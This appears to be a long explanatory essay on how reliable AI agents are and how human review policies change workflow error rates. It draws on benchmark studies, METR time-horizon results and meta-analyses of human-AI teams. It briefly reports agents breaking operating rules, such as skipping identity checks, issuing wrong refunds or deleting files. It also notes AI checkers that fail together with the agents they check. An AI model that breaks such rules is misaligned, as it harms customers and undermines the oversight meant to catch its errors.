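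In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a software team automatically blocks any code change in which an AI reviewer is more than 85% confident of a bug. The team later finds that the reviewer is right only 55% of the time when it is 90% confident, and that the rule has blocked dozens of sound changes.

In the study, agents rated their confidence after finishing each task, so a shop that wants to use those scores for selective review must hold the payment and the letter until the score arrives.

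### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" to mean only how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results. An airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check has broken a rule, even if the caller was the real customer. Agents with the same accuracy can cause different amounts of harm. Two file-management agents may both be right 80% of the time, but one may occasionally misname a folder while the other permanently deletes documents.

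Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent with 100 low-severity violations in 1,000 tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.975, as one with 25 high-severity violations, though few managers would consider the two equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages hide rare disasters, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint.

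### How 15 models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Besides the repeated runs, they tried five rewordings of each task and made tools fail 20% of the time.

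Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is measured with a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

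The dimensions improved unevenly:

- Outcome consistency stayed low to modest, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Most models coped well with tool failures and format changes, but rewording still threw many of them off.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
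- The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund.

The results on discrimination pose the most difficulty for selective review. A company could see that its new model's confidence scores match its success rate better than the old model's did, and wrongly conclude that reviewers can rely on the scores to choose which cases to check.

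The Brier score depends more on accuracy than the study's aims suggest. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.79, while one that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% scores 0.99, even though neither agent's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Rising accuracy alone should therefore have raised the overall score, which makes the small improvement more striking.

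Other features of the study limit how widely the result applies. Twenty-six tasks is a small sample, an AI model judged the safety violations, and each benchmark used a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The researchers also used settings that minimise randomness where a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no longer the strongest by the end of 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee. This result is evidence that the newer models still fall short on some office work, but the test didn't measure whether they have become more consistent or better at recognising their own errors.

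Some people expect better models to make separate reliability measures redundant, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that new benchmarks keep getting harder. Their reply is weaker for narrow, repetitive work, where an agent may become nearly perfect long before it does so on other tasks. If the refund agent were right 99.9% of the time on every request, its outcome consistency would be 0.996, and the shop would mainly still need to know how much harm a rare error could do.

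### Errors over many steps

Even a very accurate agent can often fail at long tasks. If a task needs 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99^50, or about 60%. With 100 steps it is about 37%. To complete 99% of 50-step tasks, the agent would have to fail at no more than about one step in 5,000.

This calculation assumes that every error is final, but agents often correct themselves. A coding agent may run a test, see it fail and fix the mistake. If an agent repairs half of its errors, its chance of completing the 50 steps rises from 60% to 78%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance rises to 95%. To repair an error, the agent has to notice it while it can still be undone. The refund agent, for example, can correct a letter only before sending it.

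Errors are also not independent when they cluster in a few difficult cases. At the extreme, an agent might fail every step in 1% of cases and no steps in the rest. It would still get 99% of steps right on average, but it would complete 99% of its 50-step tasks, instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent.

Clustering is a problem when a company uses a second AI as a check. Suppose the refund agent gets 10% of cases wrong and the checker misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, 1% of cases end with an undetected error. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. In the worst case, the checker would miss every error the refund agent made, and 10% of cases would end with an undetected error.

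### METR's time horizons

Agents have become much better at long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

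In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The headline horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is 50%. A horizon of 27 hours therefore refers to the expert's working time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

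These results are hard to reconcile with agents making an uncorrected error in one step out of a hundred. An agent that takes 500 steps on a task and succeeds half the time makes a fatal error only about once in 720 steps. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, so much of the improvement may come from agents recovering from their errors.

An agent with a 50% success rate can still get the same result each time it repeats a given task. METR reports that when GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With METR's six runs per task, that pattern gives an outcome consistency of between 0.67 and 0.81, whereas an agent with an even chance on every task would score 0. GPT-5 was therefore closer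 to the steady agent than to the erratic one, at least on these tasks.

A 50% success rate is a low bar for work that nobody checks. METR also calculates horizons at 80%. Its original estimates for GPT-5, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the same ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50%, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would need about nine months to do at 80% what they can now do at 50%.

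Even an 80% success rate would mean 200 wrong refunds a week. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of only about 30 seconds, but the curve is a poor guide at that level. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. If success barely changes over that range, small errors in the data can greatly change the estimated horizon at a high success rate. METR (2026) also found that its choice of tasks affects the 80% horizons more than the 50% ones, and that uncertainty about task lengths probably makes the 80% figures too low, and the 50% figures too high for the most capable models.

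The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised set of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could plausibly move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

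METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and, mostly, answers that a computer can check. The November tests included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

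AI companies' figures from their own work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's agents performed in its research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. The rate was 79% for checks on training runs, but the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. At roughly the success rate METR uses for its headline figure, the agents handled tasks of a few hours rather than 27.

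In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence at 80% success. Naam used the models' general benchmark scores to estimate METR-style horizons, which were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR did not measure those horizons directly. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80% overall.

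METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The refund desk has an advantage because it handles 1,000 short cases a week. If its auditor reworks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. At 50 refunds every Friday, the audit would take six weeks, and the shop could not change the model, the prompt or the refund rules during that time.

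## Reliability as a property of the whole workflow

People who describe reliable AI as AI plus review are judging the AI together with its oversight policy. Workflow reliability measures the two together, as the share of cases that end correctly after the AI's work and any human review. The refund desk can raise this share without changing the agent, by changing which cases the clerk reviews. Such a change can also lower it, because the clerk may introduce errors into refunds the agent got right.

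### Errors left after full review

Suppose the clerk reviews all 1,000 refunds before they take effect. Three rates determine how many end up wrong:

- *e* is the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong before review.
- *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, for example by refusing a refund the customer was owed.

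A case can end wrong in two ways. Either the AI gets it wrong and the reviewer fails to correct it, which happens in a share e(1 − d) of cases, or the AI gets it right and the reviewer spoils it, which happens in a share (1 − e)f. Adding the two gives the error rate after review:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the clerk corrects 60% of the agent's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct refunds. These figures are invented, but they show how the result depends on the agent.

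| Agent's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the clerk misses | Correct refunds the clerk spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 1 | Under 1 | 20 | 20 |

Review by the same clerk, working in the same way, cuts errors from 100 to 58 when the agent has a 10% error rate, but raises them from 20 to about 28 when the agent has a 2% error rate.

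The clerk spoils as many refunds as they correct when ed = (1 − e)f, which gives a break-even error rate of e = f/(d + f). For this clerk, that is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. Full review helps if the agent's error rate is higher than that and does harm if it is lower.

The better agent still gives the shop the better workflow, with 28 errors rather than 58. But as the agent approaches perfection, the error rate after review approaches f, so the desk can't get more than about 98% of refunds right while this clerk reviews everything.

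The break-even point depends only on the ratio of f to d. A clerk who intervenes half as often, with d at 30% and f at 1%, has the same break-even point but half the effect. Reducing f is therefore as valuable as catching more errors. If the shop required the clerk to get a second opinion before overruling the agent, and this cut f to 0.2% while d stayed at 60%, the break-even point would fall to about 0.3%.

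The formula also counts every error equally. If the errors the clerk catches are mostly overpayments of several hundred dollars, and the errors the clerk introduces are mostly short delays, review can be worthwhile well below 3.2%.

### Counting both rates in AI reviewers

Researchers who study AI models revising answers use the same formula, and they can easily measure both rates because they know the right answers. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had a language model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after being given another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 was given Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama 3.2's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers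 to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

At Llama's rates, a second look would help only a model that got more than about 41% of problems wrong. Reitich also points out that the condition is hard to meet at high accuracy. A model that is 95% accurate gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who corrects every error does net harm if they spoil more than 1 in 19 of the right answers.

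The reviewer that catches the most errors may therefore not be the most useful. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own work detected errors at the highest rate of any reviewer tested, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

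The self-reviewing model did little damage only because the model revising the answers usually left correct ones unchanged after they were rejected. Of the 18 correct answers rejected, 15 stayed the same and 3 became wrong. At the refund desk, f could likewise depend on what happens after the clerk objects. A clerk whose objection leads to a second review may spoil fewer refunds than one whose decision is final.

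Two designs can also reach nearly the same accuracy while differing in how many errors they fix and introduce. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compared broad feedback with feedback limited to narrower points. In the main pilot, the broad version corrected five wrong answers. The narrow version corrected only one, but it did not turn any right answers into wrong ones. The final scores differed by at most one question, so the scores alone would not show that the two designs behaved differently.

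### Reviewers may change as the AI improves

The most doubtful assumption in the refund-desk example is that d stays at 60% and f at 2% whether the agent gets 10% of cases wrong or 2%.

One reason for doubt is that a better agent may stop making obvious errors first, leaving the clerk with the ones that are hard to spot. Another is that the clerk may miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves and errors become rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

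Checking less can also be a rational choice. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to errors that get through. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to fix, but loses ten hours if it gets through. The best policy is then to let errors through in about 0.85% of cases, whether the AI gets 10% or 2% wrong, and to stop checking once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. As long as the worker is still checking, a better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate. In the formula, d falls from about 92% to 58% as the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%.

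That worker knows the AI's error rate. In an experiment with an AI reviewer checking short company briefs, Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer then checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The result doesn't establish how people would behave, but it shows how overconfidence in an AI can lower d without any change in the reviewer's skill.

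Pay can have the same effect. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies reviewers whose effort the employer can't observe. Suppose the shop pays the clerk a bonus for every refund that ends up correct. In their model, careful checking changes the outcome only when the agent is wrong, which happens 100 times in 1,000 with the 10% agent and 20 times with the 2% agent. The bonus would have to be five times as large with the 2% agent to keep the clerk equally careful. They prove that under any pay scheme based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Their solution is to plant known errors among the cases and pay reviewers for correcting them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

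Yin and colleagues assume that f is zero, so in their model a careless reviewer is always worse than a careful one. When f is positive, a careless reviewer can be better. With the 2% agent, the careful review in the table leaves the refund desk with 28 errors at the end of the week. If d fell to 30% and f stayed at 2%, there would be 34. But if the clerk approved everything without reading it, d and f would both be zero, and only the agent's own 20 errors would remain. Approving everything would still take some of the clerk's time and give a false impression of safety.

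A reviewer can also adapt usefully by overruling a better AI less often. In a yes-or-no decision, a clerk who overruled the agent only when it was more likely wrong than right would never make the results worse on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, that a person who combines their own information with the AI's in the ideal way always adds value. However, people may count the same evidence twice. If the clerk and the agent have read the same order record, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. When reviewers make this mistake, the AI does better alone once its capability passes a certain level. If the reviewer and the AI have mostly the same information, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than the reviewer.

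### When review saves time

Suppose checking an output takes r minutes, doing the task by hand takes m minutes, and a person must redo a share q of the outputs by hand after checking them. With the AI, the average case takes r + qm minutes of human time, so the AI saves human time only if r/m is below 1 − q.

If a refund takes six minutes by hand, 1,000 of them take 100 hours. With the 10% agent, the clerk changes 78 outputs, 60 that were wrong and 18 that were right. If the clerk redoes those 78 cases by hand, q, the share redone, is 7.8%. If each check takes two minutes, r/m, the ratio of checking time to manual time, is 0.33, below the limit of 0.92. Checking and redoing take about 41 hours in total, so the desk saves about 59 hours.

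If the clerk checks each refund by reading all the messages and looking up the order again, each check takes 5.7 minutes. That makes r/m 0.95 and raises the total to about 103 hours. The shop would have done better without the agent, unless the extra care makes the refunds more accurate.

In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts reported taking 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. Review takes 27% as long as doing the task, so using the model saves time if the expert has to redo less than 73% of the tasks. GPT-4o produced better work than the human expert on 12.5% of tasks, and redoing the other 87.5% made the whole process 0.87 times as fast as an expert working without AI. GPT-5 produced better work on 39% of tasks, and the process was 1.12 times as fast.

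The calculation understates the time models save, because it assumes an expert redoes any output that isn't better than a human's, even one that is just as good. But it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Experts should have to redo less of newer models' work, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would cap the speedup at 3.6 times for a model as fast as GPT-5, even if every output were perfect. To go faster, experts would have to check outputs more quickly or leave some unchecked.

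Leaving outputs unchecked always saves time at first, so Lijo argues that reports of time saved should also give the number of errors that got through. Dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors gives the break-even time per error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with on average.

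The same division gives the time the refund clerk spends per error removed. With the agent that gets 10% wrong and two-minute checks, the clerk removes 42 errors in 41 hours, or about 59 minutes per error. With an agent that gets 4% wrong, the clerk spends almost 38 hours removing about five errors, or nearly eight hours per error. As the agent improves, full review would, for most refunds, stop being worth the time well before it stopped reducing errors.

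### Reviewing selected cases

Selective review can avoid both problems. Suppose the clerk sees only the 100 refunds in which the agent with the 10% error rate has least confidence, and these contain 60 of its 100 errors. The clerk corrects 36 of them and wrongly changes about one correct refund, which leaves 65 errors. Full review left 58, so selective review achieves most of the improvement with a tenth of the checking.

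With the 2% agent, selective review leaves fewer errors than full review. If the 100 selected refunds contain 12 of the 20 errors, the clerk corrects about seven errors and spoils about two correct refunds. That leaves about 15 errors, compared with 20 under no review and 28 under full review. The selected refunds have an error rate of 12%, far above the clerk's break-even point of 3.2%, while the other 900 have a rate of 0.9%, below it.

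This depends on how well the agent can tell which refunds it is likely to get wrong. If it sent the clerk 100 refunds at random, the clerk would do slightly more harm than good. The value of a case matters too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) treats review as worthwhile only if the expected loss from accepting an output exceeds the cost of review plus the expected loss from errors that remain after it. A single confidence threshold will therefore rarely suit both a $20 refund and a $2,000 one.

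The reliability of a workflow in which AI flags errors for people to fix depends on both the detection and the correction. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system in which AI flags suspect US food-benefit payments for human review. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect in principle, 21 jurisdictions reached their target using AI-flagged review alone. When it flagged 60% of them, 17 did. Lowering the share of flagged errors that reviewers successfully corrected from 100% to 60% had the same effect. An agency that buys a better detector but neglects its reviewers could therefore lose much of the benefit.

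### READY: testing the policy with the agent

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to choose an oversight policy and test it together with the agent. All of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services for AI. Their method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), has four steps:

1. Run the agent on a sample of cases without human help, recording whether each result is right and any signal that could guide review, such as the agent's stated confidence.
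2. On part of the sample, find the cheapest oversight policy that meets a chosen reliability target.
3. Freeze the policy.
4. Test it on the remaining cases. It qualifies only if the lower limit of a 95% confidence estimate reaches the target, so an average just above the target isn't enough.

The last two steps guard against luck, since a threshold chosen because it worked well on one set of cases often does worse on the next. Chatrath and colleagues required policies to beat the target by five percentage points in the second step. With that margin, 95% of the policies qualified across all the targets they tried, compared with 46% without it.

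The study used a clinical audit in which agents searched patient records to answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The policy accepted a verdict if the agent's stated confidence was high enough and otherwise sent it to a reviewer. Sixteen AI systems each handled 750 cases, of which half were used to choose the policy and half to test it.

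GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy without review, 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its discrimination was poorer. Across the 16 systems, discrimination was almost unrelated to accuracy.

Both systems exceeded the target, with estimated reliability of 82.8% for GPT-5.4 and 85.6% for Sonnet 5, so their review rates correspond to slightly different levels of reliability. The gap in review rates is wider at equal reliability. To reach an estimated 80% on the test cases, GPT-5.4 needed review of 29.3% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 12.0%. But when Chatrath and colleagues also required that the agent had made no serious procedural mistake, the review rates at the 76% target rose to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and the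 gap narrowed.

Some systems needed a lot of review simply because their confidence values left few places to set a threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, most often 100%, and no threshold met the 76% requirement, so the policy had to send every case to a person. GLM-5.2's policy sent only 10.9% of cases to review. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but it failed the requirement because the lower limit of the estimate was 72.5%.

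Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without testing any human reviewers, that review would produce the right result in 90% of the cases sent to it. They calculated workflow reliability as ca + (1 − c)h, where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the AI's accuracy on those cases and h is the assumed 90%. In the terms used for the refund desk, this reviewer corrects 90% of the AI's errors and spoils 10% of its correct verdicts, however hard the case is. But a good policy sends people the hardest cases, on which they may do worse than usual.

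The results depend heavily on that assumption. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the review rate at the 76% target rises to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and nine of the 16 systems have to send every case to a person. READY makes the assumption easy to check by reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy would still qualify. For the original policies, that minimum was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A hospital could compare its own reviewers' accuracy with those figures before using either system.

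A 76% target is also very low, since it allows 240 wrong results in every 1,000. Three of the systems already had 75.7% accuracy without any review. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. This is largely a result of the method, which adds a five-point margin to the target, and the resulting 90% is the highest accuracy the assumed reviewer can achieve. The study therefore can't show how much review a workflow would need to be 95% or 99% reliable.

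Scale AI has a commercial interest in companies deciding they need this kind of evaluation, and many of the same researchers created the clinical benchmark. The basic finding, that accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review an agent needs, follows from the arithmetic, so readers can accept it without trusting the company. The specific review rates, however, depend on the company's benchmark and hypothetical reviewer.

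### A stricter limit on what goes out unreviewed

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, set a much tighter requirement, that no more than 5% of the answers released without review be wrong. They tested it on questions about company financial reports. One AI model answered each question, a second scored the answer and gave feedback, and the first could revise up to ten times. The system released answers that scored high enough and sent the remaining questions to human experts.

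Rules based only on the second model's scores did badly. Cho and Sun tried six such rules, each of which released an answer after three or five high scores in a row. Four of them released 77% to 87% of answers, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. The other two, which required perfect scores, met the error limit but released at most 1.3% of answers.

Their own method uses expert judgements of sample answers to decide which rule to approve, with at most a 10% chance of approving one that breaks the limit. With 1,000 judgements, it automated an average of 2.5% of questions, because in 27 of 30 trials there was too little evidence to approve any rule. With 5,000 judgements, the average rose to 24%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The AI was the same throughout, and the approved rule was usually the same too: release an answer if it earns one perfect score within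 ten attempts. The additional judgements only supplied the evidence that this rule was safe. The experiment used a corrected answer key in place of experts, but a company would have to pay for 5,000 expert judgements and then keep the AI unchanged for the guarantee to hold. The refund desk would need almost two years to collect that many judgements at 50 refunds every Friday.

The further the AI's error rate is below the limit, the less evidence is needed. In simulations by Cho and Sun, a workflow needed 600 judgements to reliably reach a high level of automation when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below. Better AI can therefore reduce human work both by leaving fewer cases for people to handle and by requiring fewer judgements to prove its reliability.

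However, people also get some of the remaining questions wrong, and a limit on errors in released answers doesn't cover those mistakes. Suppose people answer 90% of the remaining questions correctly, the rate assumed in READY. The approved rule releases 25% of answers, with 1.2% of those wrong, so the whole workflow is about 92% reliable. One of the rejected rules released 77%, with 5.7% of those wrong, which breaks the 5% limit. Yet it would make the workflow about 93% reliable with less than a third of the human work. If people got 98% of the remaining questions right, the workflow would be more reliable under the approved rule, at 98% compared with 95%.

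## Controlled comparisons of people, AI and the two together

The refund examples used invented rates for the clerk, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Researchers can measure such rates by testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same tasks. They call each condition an arm.

Augmentation means that people do better with AI than without it. Synergy is a stricter standard, which requires people with AI to do better than either people or AI alone.

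Suppose the shop's clerks get 85% of refunds right on their own and 91% with advice from an AI. That is augmentation, and it gives a shop that employs only clerks a reason to buy the AI. But these two figures don't show whether the shop should keep the clerks. If the AI alone gets 80% right, the clerks add 11 points and are well worth keeping. If the AI alone gets 96% right, the clerks lower accuracy by five points, and the shop would make fewer errors without them. A study that didn't test the AI alone would find the same six-point gain in both cases.

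A lack of synergy can be a reason to remove the AI rather than the person. If a shop's clerks get 95% right alone, the AI gets 80% and the two together get 91%, the shop should drop the AI.

### The average across 420 papers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers in which people worked with generative AI. Each effect size compares two arms on one measure. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), which is called augmentation. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Those experiments found no synergy on average, because the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

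Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations, which lets researchers average results measured in test scores, minutes or quality ratings. If accuracy varies among clerks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.53 means that AI raises their average accuracy by 5.3 points. If accuracy also follows a bell curve, an average clerk with AI does better than about 70% of clerks without it. A g of −0.35 would mean that clerks and AI together score 3.5 points below whichever of the two does better alone.

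Most of the experiments behind the first figure never tested AI alone, so adding the two figures does not show that AI alone beats people alone by 0.88. In some experiments the person was the better of the two, so −0.35 does not mean that AI would generally do better without people.

Using the better of the two scores as the benchmark also biases the result slightly against the combination. Even if people and AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the researchers then compare the combination with that inflated score. With 30 people in each arm and an equally noisy score for the AI, this bias would be about 0.1, too small to explain the whole gap.

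Vaccaro and colleagues had found much the same in a 2024 meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes, mostly from experiments with older, non-generative AI. Augmentation was 0.64 and synergy was −0.23. The differences between these figures and the new ones could be due to chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the new synergy figure (−0.52 to −0.18) includes the old one. The 2024 data had contained a hint of progress. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction. The new analysis, which covers almost entirely different and more recent studies, shows no sign that the trend continued.

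### When people and AI do better together

People gained more from AI when the AI was better than they were at the task. That is unsurprising, since a better adviser has more to offer, but it means that augmentation can be largest where the person contributes least. These invented figures for the refund desk show how:

| | Clerk alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over clerk alone | Gain over the better of the two |
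|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is stronger | 70% | 95% | 88% | +18 points | −7 points |
| Clerk is stronger | 90% | 80% | 92% | +2 points | +2 points |

A manager who saw only the gain over the clerk alone would think the first desk was the better advertisement for teamwork.

The 2024 meta-analysis found this pattern in real experiments. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI's advice is wrong. If the pattern still holds, a combination that outperforms both the person and the AI today could stop doing so once the AI overtakes the person.

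In the 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI lost performance on average in decision tasks, where people choose between given options, and gained in creation tasks, such as writing. This may be because, as *AutoAnalysis* found, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. The case for involving a clerk may therefore be stronger for writing a refund letter than for deciding whether to pay the refund, although a wrong payment usually does more harm than a badly worded letter.

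Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI divided the work. At the refund desk, the agent could check the order against the rules while the clerk judged photographs of damaged goods, instead of both forming a view on the whole case. Synergy could be higher but still not above zero, so this doesn't establish that dividing the work produced it. Researchers may also have divided the work mainly where people and AI had obviously different strengths.

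Experiments in which the AI explained its answers also showed more augmentation. Explanations could have this effect just by persuading people to follow advice that is usually right, without helping them spot when it is wrong. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers concentrate too much on explanations, trust and interfaces, and that success also depends on factors such as how much time people have, who has control and whether the person and the AI can obtain different information.

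Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants. If employees resemble the other participants, experiments on crowdworkers understate how much AI would help employees.

### How far to trust the average

The experiments' results differ far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than sampling error, was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. Many individual experiments could therefore show synergy despite the average loss of 0.35, and a company can't assume that its workflow will be near the average. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outliers among the 54 experiments on synergy, the loss shrank to 0.20.

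The average also mixes speed, accuracy and creative quality. If a clerk works twice as fast with AI but makes the same number of mistakes, that would count as a large gain, even though the workflow's reliability has not changed.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat their findings on what makes combinations of people and AI work as exploratory. They tested overlapping factors separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Among 20 factors with no effect, about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The link between divided work and synergy (p = 0.031) passed only narrowly, so it is worth testing in an experiment but is weak grounds for redesigning a department.

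Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation. This can happen when researchers publish small studies mainly if the results are impressive, and if so, the estimate of 0.53 is too high. A second test showed no sign of missing studies, though Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that it is inconclusive. For synergy, there was weaker evidence that smaller experiments reported larger effects.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues was itself largely autonomous, with a later audit. AI agents found the papers, decided which ones qualified and copied out the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different company's model rechecked another 30 and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. That result gives about 95% confidence that fewer than one paper in ten contains such an error, provided that the checking agent would have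 detected it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different models can miss the same errors.

Finally, the analysis lacks the newest models because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, and experiments take time to run, write up and review. AI kept improving quickly in the meantime, as METR's time horizons show. Stronger AI raises the score that people and AI together have to beat, so synergy will become rarer unless people leave more of the work to the AI or keep finding errors that it can't find itself.

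### Advice and review

Most of these experiments tested people who did a task with an AI's advice or help. A clerk who reviews refunds instead decides whether to intervene after the agent has finished the case.

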